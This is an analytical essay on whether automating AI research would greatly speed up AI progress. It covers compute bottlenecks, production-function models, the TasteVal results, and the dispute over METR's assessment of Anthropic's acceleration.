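Suppose that full automation raises q to 1 and that the number of agents grows sevenfold, so that 133 agent-hours replace what used to be one employee-hour. If q is 0.1 today, the uplift rises from 2.9 to 133, a 46-fold increase. If agents are already better and q is 0.5, the increase is smaller, from 10.5 to 133, or less than 13-fold. With q at 0.1 today, raising it to 1 would multiply research labour by 6.6 even with no additional agents and no people, nearly as much as the sevenfold growth in the number of agents does.

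Nobody has a good measurement of q, and it surely varies by task, from near zero for choosing a research direction to above 1 for some debugging. It could go well above 1 overall, since an AI system that can do all of a lab's work may do much of it better than the staff did. A forecaster who expects that will consider the sevenfold figure almost irrelevant. These figures measure labour, not how much faster research goes when labour grows but the supply of chips doesn't.

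Adding agents helps less when they all make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent fails at three-quarters of tasks of a certain kind. If its failures were independent, ten agents trying the same task would have a 94% chance of at least one success. If it fails because the model doesn't understand something, all ten will probably fail, and ten thousand would do no better. Even when an attempt succeeds, someone has to recognise which one it was.

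Statistics gives a simple formula for the case where many agents judge the same question, such as which of two ideas deserves a large experiment. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the opinions of n agents is only as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, this can never exceed 10, so 220,000 agents judge no better than 30,000. With ρ = 0.01 the limit is 100. Copies of one model share their training and so probably much of their error, though a lab can reduce the correlation by using different models, or by giving its agents different evidence to look at. The formula doesn't apply to agents that work on separate tasks. There, a shared blind spot does its damage in another way, by spreading the same bug or bad assumption through thousands of projects.

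An agent generating a hundred tokens a second thinks about twelve times as fast as Epoch AI assumes a human does, and it doesn't sleep, so it can do 36 working days of reasoning in a day. Thirty-six people can't always match that, because some steps can't begin until the previous one is finished. Epoch AI leaves speed out of its estimate, and so counts one very fast worker as equal to many slow ones. The fast worker is better for a long proof or a difficult bug, but speed helps little when the agent has to wait two days for an experiment to run.

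### Chips that agents take from experiments

Research agents need chips to run, as well as chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a tenth of OpenAI's inference hardware is about 48,000 H100 equivalents, or 4% of the company's total. In the middle case, those chips would run 220,000 agents, or between four and five per chip. If real agents are six to ten times as demanding as a plain stream, each would need between one and two chips, and running 220,000 of them would take 300,000 to 500,000 chips, or 27% to 45% of OpenAI's total.

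The lab could take some of those chips from the ones that serve customers, but the rest would have to come from training and experiments. The 56% of OpenAI's compute that was not running models comes to about 620,000 H100 equivalents. Even if experiments used all of it, leaving nothing to train the next model, 30,000 agents would have only about 20 chips each to test their ideas. With 220,000 agents, each would have fewer than three, even if the lab took no chips from experiments to run the agents.

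## Does compute for experiments cap the speed of research?

A lab with 220,000 agents and fewer than three chips per agent would have far more ideas than it could test. Researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, and every test needs chips. Many people in the field therefore expect that extra agents, however clever, would mostly lengthen the queue for chips.

One lab researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that compute was limiting experiments, citing a backlog waiting to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments, and only 10% on the final training runs of its models.

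Scarce chips would slow research less if agents could learn more from each experiment, or work out answers without running experiments. The main disagreement about compute is over how far they can do this.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, which gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. The one at the centre of this debate is

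R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is research labour and C is experiment compute. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to compute in today's mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If compute became 1% more expensive relative to labour, a lab minimising the cost of a given output would raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. The exponent ρ is calculated from σ and is negative when σ is below 1.

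Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research can never go more than twice as fast as today. At σ = 0.7 the maximum is about 5 times today's speed, and at σ = 0.9 about 500 times. At σ = 0.5 the formula is Amdahl's law again, with α as the share of the work that speeds up.

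At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α × C^(1 − α), which has no ceiling. Each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by 10^α, which is about 3.5 if α is 0.55. A lab that divided its budget optimally between labour and compute would spend a share α on labour, so spending is evidence about α. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If α were a third, ten times the labour would make research only about 2.2 times as fast. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute so well that the pace eventually rises in proportion to labour.

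The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour, fixed compute and α = 0.5.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

σ greatly affects the last column but hardly affects the first. Based on Anthropic's ratio of agent-hours to employee-hours, full automation might multiply research labour by between 13 and 46. A 13-fold increase would make research 2.6 times as fast at σ = 0.7 and 3.6 times as fast at σ = 1. A 46-fold increase would make it 3.3 and 6.8 times as fast at the same two values. So even at the optimistic value of σ, speed rises much less than labour, and the ceiling becomes important only if labour keeps growing. These figures assume that the new agents take no chips from experiments.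 If the lab used half its experiment compute to run them, every ceiling in the table would halve.

Sceptics have usually taken σ from studies of other industries. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives economic estimates that work out at about 0.45 to 0.87. With α = 0.5, those values limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. But estimates from other industries may be a poor guide to AI labs.

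### Evidence from what labs buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. They assumed that each lab bought the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case, the mix follows relative prices:

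ln(C/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to employees and a lab responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1 and the lab's budget is split between the two as before. If the lab more than doubles its compute per employee, σ is above 1, because it is replacing employees with compute.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose by a larger factor than its relative price fell. The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was therefore 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes and remove the bottleneck.

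Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because a lab with bigger models probably needs bigger experiments to improve them. They replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest model:

near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small models. If they can learn enough from a model a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The largest training runs grew much faster than computing became cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to an employee. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, so they probably can't do without it. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves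 nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

The same purchases thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what a lab is short of. Whitfill and Wu argue that if σ is below 1, better software alone could cause an explosion only if discoveries became easier as they accumulated. They consider this implausible because even a fixed human staff could then cause an explosion. They don't choose between the two versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

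The data on research compute are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second version estimates the effect of something that never changes in the data. They acknowledge that its estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, 90% for experiments, though the two sources may define training differently.

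Other figures needed guesswork too. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. The baseline estimate of 2.58 isn't robust. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, with a margin of error that included 1, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as similar to the main one, but 0.89 would mean that research has a ceiling, at about 300 times today's pace. The data also come from a decade in which labs gained compute per employee, whereas full automation would suddenly give them much more labour per chip. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with Cunningham, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

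### Chips or near-frontier experiments?

Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists typically observe firms in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula on the increases of a thousandfold or more that an explosion would involve. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because businesses gradually reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. A manufacturer might need decades to do this, but he suggests that fast-thinking agents could redesign a lab's methods in days or weeks. That seems too quick if the agents also need experiments to find out which new methods work.

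A better argument is that economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. Such researchers could fix subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and improve every part of the system a little. They could also work on things that need little compute, such as the scaffolding around a model. The production function assumes that research is limited by its weakest part, but Davidson thinks a lab needs only one good route to better AI and would pick the one where labour helps most. He gives this point the most weight.

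He also tests the low values of σ by asking how much faster AI would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today on the existing chips. He finds any speed-up below 10 times implausible, which would rule out most of the economic estimates. But as he says, a sceptic can accept the low number, and nobody has experience of such researchers that could show it is wrong.

His most important objection for the formula is that research is limited by the number of experiments a lab can run, and only indirectly by its chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware. So C would grow along with L during a software-only explosion.

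The sceptic can answer that more efficient software helps only with experiments on older models. Labs also use better software to train more capable models, so the frontier advances as fast as the compute needed for a given experiment falls. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run therefore depends on how it divides its chips between research and its largest training run, not on software efficiency. Small models are sometimes useless as a substitute. One researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful by training them on people's preferences. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all, so a lab with only small models could have tried it and given up.

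Davidson replies, first, that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, which is the same as raising x. Second, if near-frontier experiments were the constraint, progress in algorithms should have slowed already. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell considerably, yet algorithms kept improving.

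Part of the improvement in algorithms seems to have come from the growth of training runs, which weakens that second reply. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and others which found that pretraining algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Many new methods apparently help only in large runs. If labs stopped making their runs larger, they might lose some of the progress that Davidson cites as support. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capabilities stop improving, however good the algorithms become, once there is too little compute to exploit them.

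Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. He expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and possibly a large one later. The formula supports this. A hundredfold increase in labour would make research 6 times as fast at the bottom of his range and 10 times as fast at the top, while a thousandfold increase would make it 10 and 32 times as fast. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. At the past rate of one doubling every eight months, that rise would take eleven years.

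### What people at the labs expected

Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their employer had replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. This would increase labour 900-fold. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

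Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. Overall, they thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast as normal. The most cautious expected three years of normal progress to take two years, and the boldest expected sixty years of normal progress to take three. Another thought three years' worth would take less than four months, but ten years' worth would still take three or four years.

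The researchers disagreed most about how much compute a lab wastes. One said that competent researchers already choose close to the best experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ranged from about 10% to a factor of five. One researcher expected a speed-up of only 5% from better allocation of people and chips, while another suggested 10-fold to 100-fold.

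The interviewees estimated that 900 times the labour would give a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. In the production function with α = 0.5, that would put σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, so there would be a ceiling. But the same answers fit a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent between 0.10 and 0.44, which has no ceiling. The interviews therefore give more support to the claim that the gain would be far smaller than the increase in labour than to the claim that research would eventually hit a limit. Even the first claim gets only weak support, since the interviewers found all five people through their own networks and spoke to them in March 2024, before agents did much research.

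*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, written mainly by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes three imaginary labs, each with 10 million H100-years of compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and works for a year. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, and works for only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all among the best in the world, and they work so fast that they get 50 years of thinking time.

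Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp is ahead of NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp is ahead of SlowCorp, so it should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times.

Under the production function, gaining labour might help a lab much less than losing it would hurt. At σ = 1 and α = 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies research speed by 3.2, and a tenth of the labour divides it by 3.2. At σ = 0.7, those factors become 2.4 and 4.2. So SlowCorp could do terribly even if AutomatedCorp does only moderately well. Greenblatt considers this possibility and compares it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much wouldn't improve it.

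He replies that today's mix of labour and compute is unlikely to be the exact point at which more labour stops helping. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and labs have kept finding uses for both people and chips. He also imagines aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly. They could worry that faster researchers would be useless, and we know from our own labs that they would be wrong. His reply is strong against the idea that raw compute limits research. It is weaker if the limit is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, because the largest training runs grew along with the compute, so labs never had an abundance of experiments at that scale.

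### How much compute good judgement saves

*TasteVal* (2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the solutions. The model under test proposed each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

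They scored each model by the compute it saved:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

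In the production function, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding chips. It multiplies C, so it raises the maximum speed-up, which extra agents of the same ability can't do. With σ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise that maximum from 5 times to nearly 12. If the multiplier kept doubling every few months, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle than it appears in the table. However, the current pace of labs that already use such models includes some of this gain.

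Progress looks slower when measured by the best score within the full 40 hours. On that measure, models had been doubling their lead over a weak starting solution every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because scores rise more slowly as an attempt goes on. A model with slightly better ideas may therefore match the expert's final score in half the time and still finish only a little ahead. The faster trend is a good guide for a lab that wants known results sooner, and the slower one for a lab that wants results its own experts couldn't get.

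The tasks were also easier to judge than most frontier research, since scoring usually took less than ten minutes and the model could check its progress throughout. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts hadn't attempted this harder version. But it fits what Jaffe and Sherburn found in the records of the attempts. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

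None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human submissions contained nothing new either, so this doesn't prove that the models can't invent anything. Forty hours on one chip may favour combining known methods skilfully.

Two further experiments tested whether thinking can replace computing, which is what σ describes. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. Its multiplier rose by 38%, with an interval from a small loss to more than a doubling, and its total costs rose by 53%. In the other, models predicted an experiment's score before anyone ran it. A model that could do this perfectly would need hardly any chips. The best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the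 limit set by random variation in training, and would reach 90% by about October 2030 if the present trend continues.

If experimental judgement improves as quickly at the labs, forecasts change a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the chance that better research judgement alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it holds at frontier scale, and that models improve just as fast at choosing problems, which the test didn't cover. A test on single chips also can't show whether agents are getting better at predicting what will work in a run on many thousands of them. Nobody has yet published a good measurement of that skill, which is the one that would raise x.

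### How fast a lab can add chips

All these ceilings assume a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. A lab that grew at that rate would have 35% more compute after the three months it takes to train a new model, and eleven times as much after two years. An explosion lasting a few months would therefore have to run mostly on chips the lab already had, while a slower acceleration could use many more.

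Once labour is plentiful and compute is the bottleneck, research effort grows only as fast as experiment compute. That would still be rapid growth, but labs have been adding chips at about this rate for years, and so far this has brought only steady progress because new improvements also get harder to find. After an initial jump, a lab limited by compute could depend on new hardware much as it does now.

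The quickest way to get more compute for experiments is to take it from customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to run models in 2025. Moving all of that to experiments would increase them by about 80%, but only once, and it would leave no chips for the research agents and no income from users. One of the researchers interviewed by Forethought instead expected a lab to put some of its agents to work earning money for more compute. That could help a single lab outbid its rivals, but it wouldn't increase the industry's total supply much in the short run, because a new chip plant takes years to build.

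Growth in compute could slow down. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt expects this to happen by around 2030 if AI hasn't become very powerful by then, because the necessary investment will be extreme and AI chips will already take up much of the available factory capacity. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026. Agents may be able to design better chips and find the money to buy them, but a lab can't run an experiment on a chip until a factory has made it and a data centre has the space and power for it.

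## Has a lab already sped up, and was it the agents or the extra compute?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year and a half before. Most other evidence about agents concerns single tasks or small experiments, but this estimate concerns the pace of a whole lab. It also started a dispute over how much of the speedup came from the agents and how much from the chips that ran their experiments.

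### What METR found

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. The team interviewed about 15 staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), but it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

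The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty and each model's capability, so that new models can be scored on the same scale as old ones that took easier tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and the scores of newer internal models raised it.

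The result depends a lot on how METR analyses the scores. Alternative choices give anything from 1.1 (hardly an acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly three years of progress in one). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

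All these figures come from well-specified tasks, the kind agents do best. A lab could double its pace on such tasks and speed up much less on work that nobody can score automatically. Anthropic's newest models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes the models harder to tell apart.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The public version lacks METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of bottlenecks. METR reports no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for the question of what limits self-improvement, but outsiders can't check it.

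There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz reports that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the main author of the essay on slow corporations, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

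### What else could have changed the pace

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That removes one of the main alternative explanations, a single, unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* after the release of Mythos Preview.

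The timing makes it unlikely that agents started the acceleration. On Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026, four months after the scores began to climb faster. Agents did help with work that people led, but a model also reflects research done many months before its release. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. It claims that AI explains most of why progress is still fast a year later, but its reasons are redacted.

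In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues instead that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year or more later. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models account for that change, and Anthropic's show none until late 2025. If so, each lab sped up once, by about the same factor. If agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, it is odd that it looks so much like OpenAI's, which came when agents were too weak to help.

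This would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other labs are included. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, well inside METR's baseline period, so the explanation works only if the large gains came much later than the technique. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit. Future scores should help to settle the matter. A new training method makes the trend steeper once, whereas agents that keep improving should keep making it steeper, unless new improvements become harder to find just as quickly.

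Part of the change may have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a sudden gain at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a different claim, that there was a jump with no change in slope. If there was both a jump and a steeper trend, the lasting speed-up is closer to 1.6 than to 1.9, and some of the year's progress came from a step that Anthropic may not be able to repeat.

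### How much extra labour a doubling requires

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of the whole lab, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Her first step separates software from hardware. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency. If only the software part speeds up, it has to speed up by more than the total. Let a be the overall speed-up, and let k be how fast training compute was growing relative to software before the change. The speed-up in software is then

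m = a + (a − 1)k

If software used to supply two-thirds of progress, k is 0.5 and doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. If it supplied half, k is 1 and the factor is 3. Cotra gets the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimates are so uncertain.

Her second step estimates how much labour the software speed-up would take. She uses the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weight on labour and experiment compute, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour. The table applies both steps to the range of METR's results.

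| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2.0 | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 2.9 | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

Squaring magnifies any error in the measurement. METR's figure of 1.1 implies that AI has barely helped, while its figure of 2.9 implies that each researcher now does the work of fifteen or more. The choice of formula also matters. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 instead of 1, a threefold speed-up in software would need about 26 times the labour.

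Cotra's last step raises the required uplift again, because each improvement a lab finds makes the next one harder to find. Before agents helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. At the new pace, the lab uses up the easy improvements faster while its staff grows at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

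A tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with what agents were doing. In August, agents in Anthropic's research organisation ran for 19 hours for every employee-hour. For those hours to multiply research labour by 10, an average agent-hour would have to be worth nearly half a researcher's hour. If agents spent four-fifths of that time waiting, each hour of real work would have to be worth about 2.4 researcher-hours. Agents that run without an employee would lower these figures. But Cotra means a researcher who gets ten days of work done in each day, which is more valuable than a team of ten or ten agents working side by side.

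### What researchers report about themselves

Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with estimates by Anthropic's staff. They put their gain in output at about fourfold in March, and by the autumn they informally estimated it at about twelvefold.

Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, according to METR (2026), which gave experienced open-source developers tasks to do with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In a later trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer, and by an estimated 4% for new recruits. METR believes the true gain in the later trial could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out.

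In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk. METR was objecting to the use of such answers to show that AI was *not* close to automating research, so exaggeration by enthusiastic staff isn't the only problem.

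A researcher can also honestly report a twelvefold gain without doing research twelve times as fast. Agents make it easy to produce tools, charts and extra tests that the researcher would once have skipped. Estimating how long all of that would have taken by hand gives a large number, but many of those hours would have gone into work of little value.

Randomised trials don't rely on self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't test the twelvefold claim directly. It does show that a few months of model progress can make a person's work much faster, at least on a task with a clear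 score.

The increase from 4 to 12 is also strange. If staff really had three times as much help in the autumn as in March, software progress should have sped up by about a further 70% under Cotra's square-root rule, but the public scores since late 2025 look more like a straight line. Improvements may have become harder to find almost exactly as fast as agents got better, as Cotra's last step suggests, or researchers may have overstated the change. Because the figures in the table vary so much, the match between 10 and 12 only weakly supports either number.

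### When the lab also runs more experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), published on 28 November. He argues that if agents made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

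Tadepalli uses a version of the Cobb-Douglas function from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour by K while the number of staff stays the same. An additional chip for experiments is now worth more than before, because researchers have more ideas to try on it. With these exponents, the value of one more chip is proportional to (K/C)^0.55. If chips cost the same as before, the lab should keep adding them until that value is back at its old level, which happens when C has also risen by a factor of K. The pace of software progress is then

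K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

How much of the speed-up we can attribute to AI therefore depends on how many chips Anthropic added beyond its earlier trend. For a fourfold gain in labour, the split between AI and extra chips would be as follows:

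| Experiment compute, relative to trend | AI | Compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Doubled | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Quadrupled | 44% | 36% | 20% |

The reply also weakens the case for a tenfold uplift. If compute grew in step with labour, 2 to 3 times the labour could be enough to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. Staff estimates of a 12-fold uplift would then be much too high.

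The weakest part is the assumption that chips cost the same however many the lab wants. A 2.5-fold increase can't come from reallocation alone if research already uses more than 40% of a lab's chips, and taking chips from customers means giving up revenue. Tadepalli concedes that the cost probably rises, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. He calculates that AI's share would reach 80% if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In his formula, that is AI's share of the credit it splits with compute. With a fifth of the acceleration still due to other causes, AI's share of the whole would be about 64%.

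Anthropic might also have moved chips too slowly to keep up with its agents. For AI's share of the divided credit to reach 80%, the lab must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, since frontier labs watch their compute allocation so closely. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said code no longer held them back, only ideas and compute. These remarks show that staff ran more experiments and wanted chips for them, but not that the supply of chips grew faster than before.

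Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Anthropic had little reason to buy the additional experiment compute until it had agents to use it, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the results. Tadepalli thinks METR may have done this. But the agents wouldn't have achieved the same speed-up on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute both rose 2.5-fold, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast. With the same labour but no additional chips, it would be only about 1.7 times as fast, and the overall speed-up would fall from 2 to about 1.4. The 1.4 figure is the relevant one for a software-only explosion.

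A monthly record of Anthropic's experiment compute since early 2025, kept separate from training and inference, would do much to settle the argument. If experiment compute stayed on trend after October 2025, Tadepalli is wrong about what happened, even if his model is right about what the lab should have done. If it rose about as much as researchers' productivity, METR's 80% includes a large contribution from extra compute. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, but a single snapshot doesn't show growth. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment. The check wouldn't have shown how much experiment compute grew anyway.

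Even with the record, a lab would still have to measure the productivity gain itself. It could do that by randomly assigning better agents to some teams and a larger compute quota to others, then comparing what they discover. Anthropic has a reason to want the answer, since its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the cause.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

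OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to what actually comes next.

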